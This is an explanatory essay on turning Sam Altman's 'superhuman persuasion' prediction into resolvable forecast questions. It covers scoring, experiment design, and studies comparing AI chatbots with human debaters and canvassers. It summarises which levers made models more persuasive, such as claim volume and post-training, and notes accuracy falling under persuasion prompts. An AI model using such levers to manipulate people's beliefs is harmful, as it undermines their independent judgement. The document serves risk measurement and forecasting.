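# Writing resolvable forecasts about AI persuasion and manipulation

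## What a forecast question is, and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a much-quoted forecast about it on 25 October 2023. He wrote on X that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it became "superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

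It is hard to say what would have shown Altman wrong, because his prediction has no date and he defined neither half of it. The post makes a claim about order, so it fails if AI becomes superhuman at general intelligence first, or reaches both levels at about the same time. But until superhuman general intelligence arrives, Altman's defenders can tell doubters to wait, and even then the two sides would have to agree on what had arrived. The nearest standard term for the second half is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental work. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman calling AGI "not a super-useful term", and Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes a later podcast remark of his, "we never defined that".

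People have judged the prediction anyway, and they disagree. About a week after the post, Fox News quoted one commentator, Phil Siegel, who thought that with some AI technology "we are already at that point", and another, Aiden Buzzetti, who saw "nothing superhuman about it". Two years later, *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025), an article in the technology news outlet The Decoder, declared Altman right, largely because of lawsuits and medical reports about people who had become dependent on chatbots. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) sorted persuasive ability into four tiers. Linch's best guess put current AI between the median human and the median professional, two tiers short of "genuinely superhuman". The Decoder and Linch could agree on every fact and still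 disagree about the prediction, because The Decoder considered harm to vulnerable users, while Linch compared AI with professional persuaders.

### The parts of a forecast question

A forecast question is a prediction rewritten so that strangers can agree afterwards on whether it came true. Here is an invented one:

> Will an AI beat professional fundraisers by at least 5 percentage points in the first persuasion experiment published in 2027 that compares the two?

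The event is the AI winning by that margin, and the date is the calendar year 2027. The resolution criteria are the written rules for which facts make the headline question resolve YES or NO. Here they would have to specify who counts as a professional fundraiser, whether a preprint counts as published, and which percentage is being compared. The resolution source supplies the facts, and in this case it is the published study. The resolver is the person, panel or program that applies the criteria and declares the outcome. Platforms differ on who can be a resolver.

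Metaculus' *FAQ*, the handbook of a large forecasting website, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two forecasters read the criteria carefully but understand the question differently, they cannot both get a fair score. On Metaculus, a question has an open date, when forecasting starts; a close date, after which nobody can change a forecast; and a resolution date, when the answer should be known. The resolution date is often only a guess, so the question's text has to state the period it covers. Metaculus takes "before 2027" to mean before midnight at the start of 1 January 2027 in Coordinated Universal Time.

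A useful check on a draft question is the Clairvoyance Test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. One example that does not clearly pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", since nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. Altman's prediction has the same problem, because a clairvoyant who had watched every conversation between now and 2040 would still need to ask what "superhuman" meant. In such cases, Metaculus advises breaking the theme into several specific propositions and asking about each.

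The invented question is binary, meaning it can resolve only YES or NO. A numeric question on the same study would ask by how many percentage points the AI beat the fundraisers, and forecasters would spread their probability over a range of possible answers. Binary questions are easier to read and score. But they lose information, because margins of 5.1 and 25 points both count as YES while 4.9 counts as NO. When there is no good reason to choose a threshold of 5 over 4 or 8, the numeric form is usually better because it doesn't present an arbitrary threshold as meaningful.

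Some questions never get an answer. Metaculus keeps two labels for these. "Ambiguous" is for cases where the state of the world is unclear, and "Annulled" is for cases where the world is clear enough but the question is not, or where one of its assumptions has collapsed. Neither kind is scored, so one word, annulment, can do for both (some sites show it as N/A). Both of these examples from the handbook have obvious counterparts in persuasion research:

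- A question about the average price of a ransomware kit relied on a yearly Microsoft report. Microsoft left the figure out that year, and the resolvers found no substitute.
- A question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" failed because researchers define ignition in different ways.

The question writer has to decide in advance what happens to the fundraiser question if nobody publishes such an experiment in 2027. If a missing study means NO, the forecast is partly about whether researchers will publish one, and a low probability may only reflect doubts about their funding. If a missing study means annulment, the forecast is purely about persuasion, but everyone who worked on it may get no score.

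A subtler fault, which matters for a prediction like Altman's, is that some questions can resolve YES but not, in practice, NO. Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A news report could have established YES, but establishing NO would have required searching the affairs of every such market, so the resolvers annulled the question, closing it without an outcome. Metaculus holds that such questions should be annulled even when the event plainly happens, because forecasters would otherwise learn that only YES counts and raise their probabilities. "AI will become superhumanly persuasive" has the same fault, because without a date there is no point at which it could resolve NO.

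### Scoring one forecast

Once a binary question has resolved, the commonest simple way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write *p* for the probability the forecaster gave to YES, and let the outcome be 1 for YES and 0 for NO:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives the fundraiser question a probability of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it resolves YES and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it resolves NO. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

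Because the error is squared, forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting a probability they do not believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7, and reports 0.7, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same forecaster reports 0.9, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since an event with a 30% chance happens fairly often, and it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

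### How a persuasion experiment works

The "5 percentage points" in the invented question would be measured in a belief-change experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows the usual parts of one. Each persuadee (the person whose mind is to be changed) first rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over three items. Software then randomly assigned the persuadee, on arrival, to one of several text conversations. In some, an AI tried to persuade them, and in others a human did. In the control conversation, an AI chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards, the persuadee answered the same items. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or a machine.

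Random assignment is meant to make the groups alike. If persuadees could choose their partner, people who were already curious about AI or already wavering might end up in one group, and their openness would be mistaken for the AI's skill. The control conversation is needed because people's answers change when they are asked the same question twice. Some people answered carelessly the first time, and others reconsider on their own. The persuasive effect is the change that remains after subtracting the control group's change.

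Twelve invented people are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Group | Agreement before → after | Average change | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control conversation | 40→42, 55→54, 62→65, 30→30 | +1 | baseline |
| Human persuader | 45→52, 60→62, 35→43, 50→57 | +6 | 6 − 1 = 5 pp |
| AI persuader | 38→52, 58→63, 47→62, 52→62 | +11 | 11 − 1 = 10 pp |

The AI's advantage over the human is 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points (pp). Published studies seldom just subtract one average from another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the same quantity with a statistical model that also accounted for each person's starting attitude and the issue under discussion.

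These are points on the agreement scale, so an effect of 5 pp could come from everyone moving by 5 points, or from one person in ten moving by 50 while the rest stayed put. It does not mean that 5% of people changed sides. A difference in points is also not the same as a percentage increase. In the table, the AI is 5 points more persuasive than the human, which is also "100% more persuasive". Headlines may use either figure, so whoever writes a forecast question has to specify which one is meant.

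Four people per group are far too few for a reliable estimate. Researchers show this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. The interval for the 5-point advantage depends on the variance of individual changes within each group, which is the sum of squared distances from the group's mean divided by 3, one less than the number of people. The variance is 20.7 for the AI group and 7.3 for the human group. The standard error is the square root of 20.7/4 + 7.3/4, or about 2.6 points. The usual rule for large samples extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.2 to 10.2. With so few people, a statistician would use a larger multiplier and get a wider interval. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible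 with the AI having no advantage.

Now suppose each group had 400 people, with the same averages and the same spread. The standard error shrinks to about 0.26 and the interval to roughly 4.5 to 5.5. The AI's advantage is now beyond reasonable doubt, but the fundraiser question is still ambiguous because its threshold of 5 is in the middle of the interval. The question resolves YES if only the estimate has to reach 5, and NO if the lower end of the interval has to reach it. The question's writer has to specify which rule applies before anyone sees the data.

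Researchers can also be tempted to choose their measure after seeing the results. A team that measures several outcomes, on several issues, with several AI models can usually find some combination that looks impressive. The standard safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan containing the main outcome and the analysis before they collect data. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered each of their four studies on the Open Science Framework, a public archive. Forecasters can also use the plan to settle which number in a long paper resolves the question.

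### Four things people call persuasion

When a person's answer moves on a scale, their belief has changed, or at least their stated belief. Sam Altman described a similar worry in October 2025, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). He suggested that if the whole world talks to one model, it might subtly convince people of something with no intention behind it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people "pretty hard to persuade". An experiment of the kind above could not settle their disagreement, because the AI in it is instructed to persuade and the conversation is over in minutes.

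Changing what people do is different from changing their attitudes. Someone may come to agree that a charity does good work but keep their money, or donate mainly to end a conversation. In their fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues replaced the agreement scale with a donation. Each persuadee could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the researchers compared the average share given with the control group's. A difference of one percentage point is a penny per person. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, measured both attitudes and petition signatures, which makes it possible to test whether the two change together.

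An AI can also be tested on winning arguments before judges, as in competitive debating. Debaters aren't expected to convince their opponents, and the judges decide who argued better, so a judge can award the round to a case she thinks is false. The natural measure is the win rate, the share of contests the AI wins, which no formula converts into points of changed belief.

Payment and threats get people to do things without changing their minds. An AI with $10,000 to hand out will get more compliance than the same AI with $10, but only because its budget is bigger. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, treats influence as the broad category and reserves "persuasion" for influence that appeals to a person's thinking in a way that the person could in principle resist. This definition excludes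 coercion but includes manipulation as a covert kind of persuasion, though other researchers classify manipulation differently. Linch's much broader definition covers anything that shifts people's beliefs, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what the persuader wants. Altman's post is compatible with any of these definitions, and on a loose enough reading, a chatbot could fulfil its prediction by paying people well without convincing anyone.

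## Turning "superhuman persuasion" into a claim that can be checked

Altman's prediction needs a defined human baseline as well as a date. People who accept the same experimental results still disagree about whether superhuman persuasion has arrived, because they are comparing AI with different humans.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*, 900 people took part, and in some debates one side received basic facts about the other, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two did not tie. Salvi told Dolan that AI's superhuman persuasiveness was "already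 a reality". Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, called Altman's post "prophetic".

Sceptics replied that being more persuasive than paid volunteers in a chat window doesn't make a program superhuman at persuasion, just as beating randomly chosen people at chess doesn't make it superhuman at chess.

The reply is fair, but persuasion, unlike chess, has no world champion and no rating list from which to choose one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) recounts that the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers in 1968 that he could go a decade without losing to a computer, and won the bet in 1978. The bet specified a human, a deadline and a game with rules about who wins, so both sides could tell who had won. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov was the world champion, so nobody needed to ask whether he was a fair comparator.

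Testing AI against stronger human opponents did not settle whether it is superhuman at persuasion either. Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the AI beat them too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, discussed the result under "Superpersuasion" and called it definitive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, agreed that AI is superhuman "on paper" but found no sign of it in elections or on social media. Linch accepted that the AI had won but still rated it below the median professional, giving more weight to how little influence AI seems to have outside the laboratory. All three accept the experiment's result but disagree about whether typed conversations with paid strangers are the right test.

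### Seven choices

Whoever writes a forecast question has to specify in advance the AI, the comparator, the people to be persuaded, the medium and time allowed, the outcome, how long the change must last, and the margin by which the AI must win.

"An AI" could mean a public chatbot with a short prompt, or the same chatbot with web search, a file on the persuadee, special training and a bank account. These extras can change the result. Dolan reports that GPT-4 did not significantly outperform human debaters without personal information about the persuadee, so the answer to "Is GPT-4 more persuasive than people?" depends on whether it was given that information. Naming one model makes a test repeatable, but the question becomes outdated when the model does. Allowing any AI avoids that problem but includes private systems that no outsider can test. Such systems are a real possibility. The UK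 AI Security Institute, which funded Hackenburg and colleagues, does not let them share most of their transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with how much they changed people's views could be used to train a persuasion model. A sensible compromise is to allow any model that was open to the public when the experiment ran, and to specify its tools and spending limit in the criteria.

The median person is a cheap comparator to recruit, but beating an average player doesn't make a chess program superhuman, and the same objection applies to persuasion. Comparing AI with people selected for their performance answers that objection better. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and kept roughly the top tenth, which ensures skill at the exact task in a way that a job title does not. Professionals are the natural choice if the worry is about elections or fundraising,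 though a canvasser's skill at persuading people in person may not carry over to typing. The choice of comparator alone can change the answer. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model ranked 6th of 21 debaters, better than the typical debater and worse than the best.

Luck can distort what seems like the strictest test, comparing the AI with the best individual human. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 separate estimates of how persuasive individual humans were. When they estimated each person in isolation, three came out above the AI by a margin that would pass an ordinary significance test. If every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such results. A question that resolved NO whenever any human beat the AI would therefore have resolved NO because of noise. Question writers can avoid this by requiring that the most persuasive humans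 be picked on one set of conversations and tested on another.

Teams are even harder to beat. Clark quotes a Google DeepMind paper that defines superintelligence as exceeding "large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also had teams in mind when they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They allowed the humans "simple automated tools", and the criteria have to specify which tools qualify, because a team that can consult the same AI will seldom lose to it by much, however good the AI becomes.

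Most experiments use volunteers, who have at least agreed to listen. People who start out opposed are a better test of persuasion, and the evidence on them is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of initial opponents supported the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. But in Salvi's experiment, GPT-4's advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions. Forewarning can mean telling people that their partner is an AI or that it will try to change their minds. Telling them it is an AI may do little, since about three-quarters of those who debated GPT-4 guessed what it was, and people who believed they were facing an AI changed their views more. If the criteria specify only "voters", a study of volunteers could resolve a question that forecasters took to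 be about the electorate. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections whose chatbots texted voters, only 1.7% of whom replied.

Text suits the AI. In Hackenburg's first study, the debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and began almost at once, so equal time gave the AI far more words. Speech would narrow that gap and give humans a voice and a face, although the same researchers cite recent work in which video added only a little to political messages. Longer conversations can favour the human. The median conversation in that study lasted fourteen minutes, which is too short to build the trust that a friend or a family doctor relies on to persuade. A question that doesn't specify the medium will probably resolve on text, because text studies are cheaper to run.

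Stated agreement is an easy outcome to measure, but the persuadee gives up nothing by agreeing. Donations do cost money, but Linch doubts that giving away fractions of a pound tells us much about real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor object to an earlier evaluation in which people could forfeit a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. They want to know whether AI can get people to do things that are bad for them. It is easy to spot a mismatch between the outcome and the concern, such as when a question meant to address fraud or sabotage resolves on a five-minute opinion survey.

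Whether a forecast resolves YES can depend on when persuasion is measured. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their persuadees, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the people they reached, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. A question that required a lead of at least 5 points would have resolved YES on the day of the conversations and NO ten months later. An immediate measure is quick and precise, but a delayed one is closer to what most people mean by changing someone's mind. The delayed measure needs a resolution date at least a year out, and many persuadees drop out before the follow-up.

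The claim also needs a margin. "Significantly better" is a poor threshold because a large enough study can detect a trivial lead. A ratio can mislead because it can rise even as both effects shrink. In the follow-up figures, the AI went from being 1.8 times as persuasive as humans to nearly five times, while both effects collapsed and the human one could no longer be distinguished from zero. A margin in points is safer. Another option is to compare the AI's lead with the gap between skilled and ordinary humans. The AI beat champion debaters by 4.6 points, while the debaters beat random crowd workers by 3.6, which gives "superhuman" a meaning that doesn't depend on a round number. The writer should also specify which version of a paper counts. In June 2026 Clark quoted the AI's lead over canvassers in donations as 10.8 points, but the later version of the same paper gives 14.7, so a 12-point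 threshold would be met only under the later version.

### Four hard cases

The first difficult case is an AI that pays people. It might offer each persuadee $500 to sign a petition, and most would sign. The criteria can ban payments or give the human comparator the same budget. With equal budgets, the AI gets credit only for spending the money better, for instance by working out who would sign for $20. Threats need an outright ban, because letting both sides blackmail people would not be an acceptable experiment. If the outcome is a stated belief, the payment must not depend on the answer, or the study will measure what people say for money.

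An AI's persuasive advantage can come entirely from writing faster. Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's throughput, the amount of text it produces per unit of time, to about the debaters' level. Its lead over coached debaters, who had practised against it, fell to 0.0 points. Whether the unrestricted AI's win should count depends on what the forecast is about. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes how people dismissed Deep Blue's victory as brute force, but the victory stood because the rules of chess didn't limit how fast a computer could think. If the forecaster cares about what AI will do to a text-message campaign, speed should count, since nobody running the campaign will slow the AI down. If the claim is that AI finds better arguments, throughput has to be equal. The two versions can go into separate questions. Equal throughput still doesn't guarantee conversations of equal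 length. The slowed AI kept people talking for 6.4 turns on average, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters.

An AI that talked to fifty million people and moved each by a tenth of a point would fail every threshold discussed so far. An ordinary experiment would be too small to detect the effect. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, narrowing the 95% interval to a tenth of a point either side would take about 300,000 people in each group. A canvasser is also the wrong comparator, because no canvasser talks to fifty million people. A question about this AI has to compare whole populations, or regions that did and did not receive its messages. It also has to specify whether anyone must have intended the change, because Altman's worry in the Cowen interview was about accidental persuasion.

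The last case is the reverse, in which a single person determined not to give in does so after months of conversation. Many people would call this the most superhuman feat of the four. Yet it would not show up in an average over hundreds of volunteers, and one such event proves little, because an AI that works on ten thousand resisters will find one who was about to change their mind anyway. Humans have also done this. Users of the prediction market Manifold got one self-declared holdout to give in after about a month, partly by donating to charity. To make this a forecast question, researchers would have to enrol many people who had committed in advance to refusing, randomly assign each to an AI or a human team for the same number of months, and compare the share who gave in.

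### Thresholds, ceilings and scale

The 5-point threshold in the fundraiser question was arbitrary, as any other would be, but a question with an arbitrary threshold can still be fair. Recessions and droughts are also defined by arbitrary thresholds, and people forecast both. Asking about several thresholds at once, such as any lead at all, 5 points and 10 points, avoids making a single one define "superhuman". Tadepalli and Linch could give the same answer at each threshold and still disagree about the word.

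But a row of thresholds settles only the margin. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists Narayanan and Kapoor's persuasion prediction among those already falsified or soon to be. The obvious evidence against the prediction is Hackenburg's donation study, where the AI's effect was more than three times that of professional fundraisers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the fundraisers worked alone, and that giving up to £1 to Save the Children is hardly acting against one's own interest. Changing the threshold would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the comparator and the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their prediction needed care to make precise, and gave the example of how much slack to allow for human impatience. There would be less to argue about now if they had settled those points in 2025.

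Another objection is that persuasion has a low skill ceiling. Nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because ordinary players already play it perfectly. Persuasion might be limited in the same way, though less strictly, if so much depends on the listener's mood, history and interests that the best possible persuader is only slightly better than a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that persuasion has a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to the limit.

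Some of the evidence is consistent with a ceiling on persuasion. Within each class of human persuader, individuals differed very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Roughly eight hours of coaching improved the champion debaters by a single point, which could have been chance. But the AI's effect was 13.9 points and the best individual human estimate was 9.9, so the humans had not reached the limit for a short text conversation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* uses protein structure prediction to make the general point that a plateau in human performance may not be the limit. Human methods had stalled at around 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached around 90%.

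A narrower version of the ceiling argument is still plausible. When the AI was held to human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, so there may well be a limit on how persuasive a given number of words can be, which the AI gets around by using more words. Adding more has diminishing returns, though. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims in a conversation, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Going from the slowed AI's 12 claims to the unrestricted AI's 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points. If the pattern held, another 4 points would take over a hundred claims, and it is hard to imagine anyone reading that many in 15 minutes. A forecaster who believes this should doubt any threshold far above today's lead. No comparable experiments have tested the argument for costly actions or long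 relationships.

The third argument is that AI may never be more than slightly better than humans at persuasion, but even a slight advantage is dangerous if the AI can talk to everyone. Suppose a campaign texts ten million voters and 1.7% reply, as in Tadepalli's example, which gives 170,000 conversations. If the AI wins five more votes per hundred conversations than human canvassers would, it gains 8,500 votes, enough to decide a very close race and few others. Most of the danger comes from the number of voters contacted, though. An AI exactly as good as a canvasser would win no more votes per conversation, but it could hold all 170,000 conversations when the campaign might have had staff for a few thousand.

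Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, warns that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder than it looks, and the record so far supports this. Tadepalli notes that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and that polls in key races then underestimated the Democrats by about four points. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. This is decent evidence against large effects but almost no evidence against small ones, since a half-point shift would be undetectable given a four-point polling error, and results from advertisements may not apply to conversations. The argument from scale therefore remains open, but it is not a reason to lower the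 threshold for "superhuman". It needs a separate question that covers both reach and effect.

### A checklist for Altman's sentence

Altman's sentence contains a claim about ability, a claim about order and a remark about consequences. The ability claim needs splitting, because changing an opinion and overcoming a refusal are such different feats. That makes four questions:

1. **Opinion:** Will a publicly available AI change strangers' opinions more than professional persuaders do?
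2. **Refusal:** Will an AI get people to do something costly that they have resolved not to do, more often than a trained human team?
3. **Order:** Will AI pass one of those two tests well before it outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly all mental work?
4. **Consequences:** Will conversations with AI measurably change how a whole population votes, spends or behaves?

The question about order borrows its first milestone from either the opinion or the refusal question, and the writer has to say which. It also needs a source for the general-intelligence milestone, a minimum gap to stand for "well before", and a rule for what happens if neither milestone arrives by the deadline. "Strange" has no measure, so the question about consequences asks for a detectable effect instead. The other three questions need all seven choices filled in:

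| Choice | Opinion | Refusal | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Any model open to the public, with its tools listed | The same, with a spending limit equal to the humans' | Whatever AI the campaign or company used |
| Comparator | The average professional persuader | A trained team without AI help | Similar places or groups without the AI |
| Persuadee | Volunteers, with opponents reported separately | People who committed in advance to refusing and know that someone will try to move them | Everyone the AI was meant to reach, including those who ignored it |
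| Medium and time | Text, equal minutes, with a speed-matched result as a separate question | Any remote medium, over equal months | As it happened |
| Outcome | Agreement on a scale | A costly act, with payments and threats banned | Recorded behaviour |
| Duration | Immediately, and again after several months | Until the act is complete | Until the vote, purchase or other decision |
| Margin | Several thresholds, in points | Difference in the share who give in | An effect distinguishable from zero, and a minimum size |

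## Experiments that measure changed beliefs and behaviour

A question about whether AI changes opinions more than professionals do needs an experiment with both in it, and the four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues come closest. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 persuadees. Three studies measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals, and the fourth measured donations. The AIs were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the attitude studies, the researchers told every model to persuade by supplying information. These were their human opponents:

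| Comparator | Skill and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 ordinary crowd workers | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 crowd workers who did best in a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 world championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, who received the issues seven days in advance | 5.9 pp |

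The experts had a financial incentive to try. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same tiered prizes as the selected laypeople, and the researchers offered cash bonuses of £1,000.

Job titles were a poor guide to skill at this task. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet the AI's lead over them was slightly larger than its lead over the tournament's best crowd workers. The chat software may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage. It blocked pasting, which kept out AI-written replies but also the prepared answers a campaign worker might use when texting voters. It also prevented the humans from typing while they waited for their partner's reply.

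In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and they were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI's.

### Speed and the number of claims

In the second study, 43 elite debaters got a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. The researchers then tested whether the AI was winning because it wrote so much so quickly.

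Slowing the AI down was simple, because the software could hold back each reply for about a minute and a half. Shortening its messages was harder. Some models wrote more than the researchers asked for and others wrote less, so the researchers set a new target length each day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of conversations already collected, and M is the AI's average message length so far. If the debaters average 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the AI's next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its final average down to 51. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points.

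This is good evidence that the lead comes from throughput, but the limits changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable claims drives persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once they had adjusted for claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for less of the variation, 75%.

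However, the researchers did not randomise the number of claims independently. A curious persuadee who keeps asking questions will draw out more claims and may also be easier to persuade. The number of claims is therefore a plausible explanation for the AI's lead, but a poor substitute for measuring it. A forecasting question that resolved on claims per conversation would be easy to settle, but a chatbot could reach the threshold by being long-winded.

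### How one paper can resolve eight questions differently

Suppose a question requires the AI to win by at least 5 points. The answer depends on which of the paper's comparisons the question is about:

| Wording of the question | AI's lead, with 95% interval where it matters | Resolves |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions, against random crowd workers | 8.2 | YES |
| Opinions, against the best crowd workers | 5.6 | YES |
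| Opinions, against elite debaters | 4.6 | NO |
| Opinions, against professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | YES on the estimate, NO if the whole interval must reach 5 |
| Opinions, AI at human speed against coached debaters | 0.0 | NO |
| Opinions, 5 to 10 months later, against all the humans | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | NO, though YES to "any lead at all" |
| Donations, against professional canvassers | 14.7 (11.3 to 18.1) | YES |
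| A new donation about 4.5 months later | 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0) | NO |

The donation result is the largest number in the table, but it is measured in pence out of a £1 bonus, so 14.7 can't be compared directly with 4.6. AI conversations raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group and canvassers raised them by 6.6, a difference of 14.7 pence. The AI got more people to give (6 more in every hundred) and got larger gifts from those who gave.

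The canvassers should have been familiar with the task, since their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. But those donors gave their own money, about £36 each on average, while people in the experiment were deciding what to do with a pound that the researchers had just given them. The study settles a question about small gifts from a windfall, but it would be hard to justify using it for one about regular donors.

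Among the 2,782 people from the attitude studies who answered the follow-up survey, 14% of the AI's immediate effect remained (1.9 of 12.9 points), compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so they could have chosen the analysis after seeing the data, although they reused the models they had preregistered for the main results.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that 57% of a chatbot's effect on immigration attitudes remained after five weeks. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, that 36–42% remained after one month. The studies used different issues and models, so their results don't form a single decay curve. Still, a question that requires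 a 5-point lead after one month probably requires an immediate lead of 9 to 14 points, well above any effect on attitudes that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

### What would make the number grow

The *Science* paper is the best source for forecasting how persuasive next year's AI will be, though it included no human persuaders and so can't show whether AI or humans persuade better. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, and varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person.

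Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points to the 10.6-point baseline for the leading models of the time. Among the commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness.

Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, mattered more than model size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and had it choose from at least 12 candidates at every turn. This added 2.3 points for open-source models, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. Telling a model to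 use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

In the *Science* study, personal information about the persuadee added less than half a point. This is surprising because in Salvi's experiment, GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans only when it had such information. The *Science* estimate deserves more weight because it comes from far more people and several methods of personalisation. If a forecasting question specifies that the AI has a file on each persuadee, the file will probably make little difference.

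Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI with all of these advantages combined would achieve 15.9 points. In the 2026 studies, commercial models with no special training for persuasion averaged 13.9 points. The comparison is loose because the issues differed, but it shows no sign of a sudden jump in persuasiveness. Forecasters should probably expect gains of a few points in some years and none in others, depending on what developers train for. Training a model to be more careful with facts might make it less persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, instructing GPT-4o to use information cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

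### Why studies disagree about AI and humans

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. They estimated Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers, at 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimate would be a half-point lead for the AI, and the top of the interval would be a lead of about 2.3 points. The leads of 4.6 to 8.2 points in the later experiments are well above that.

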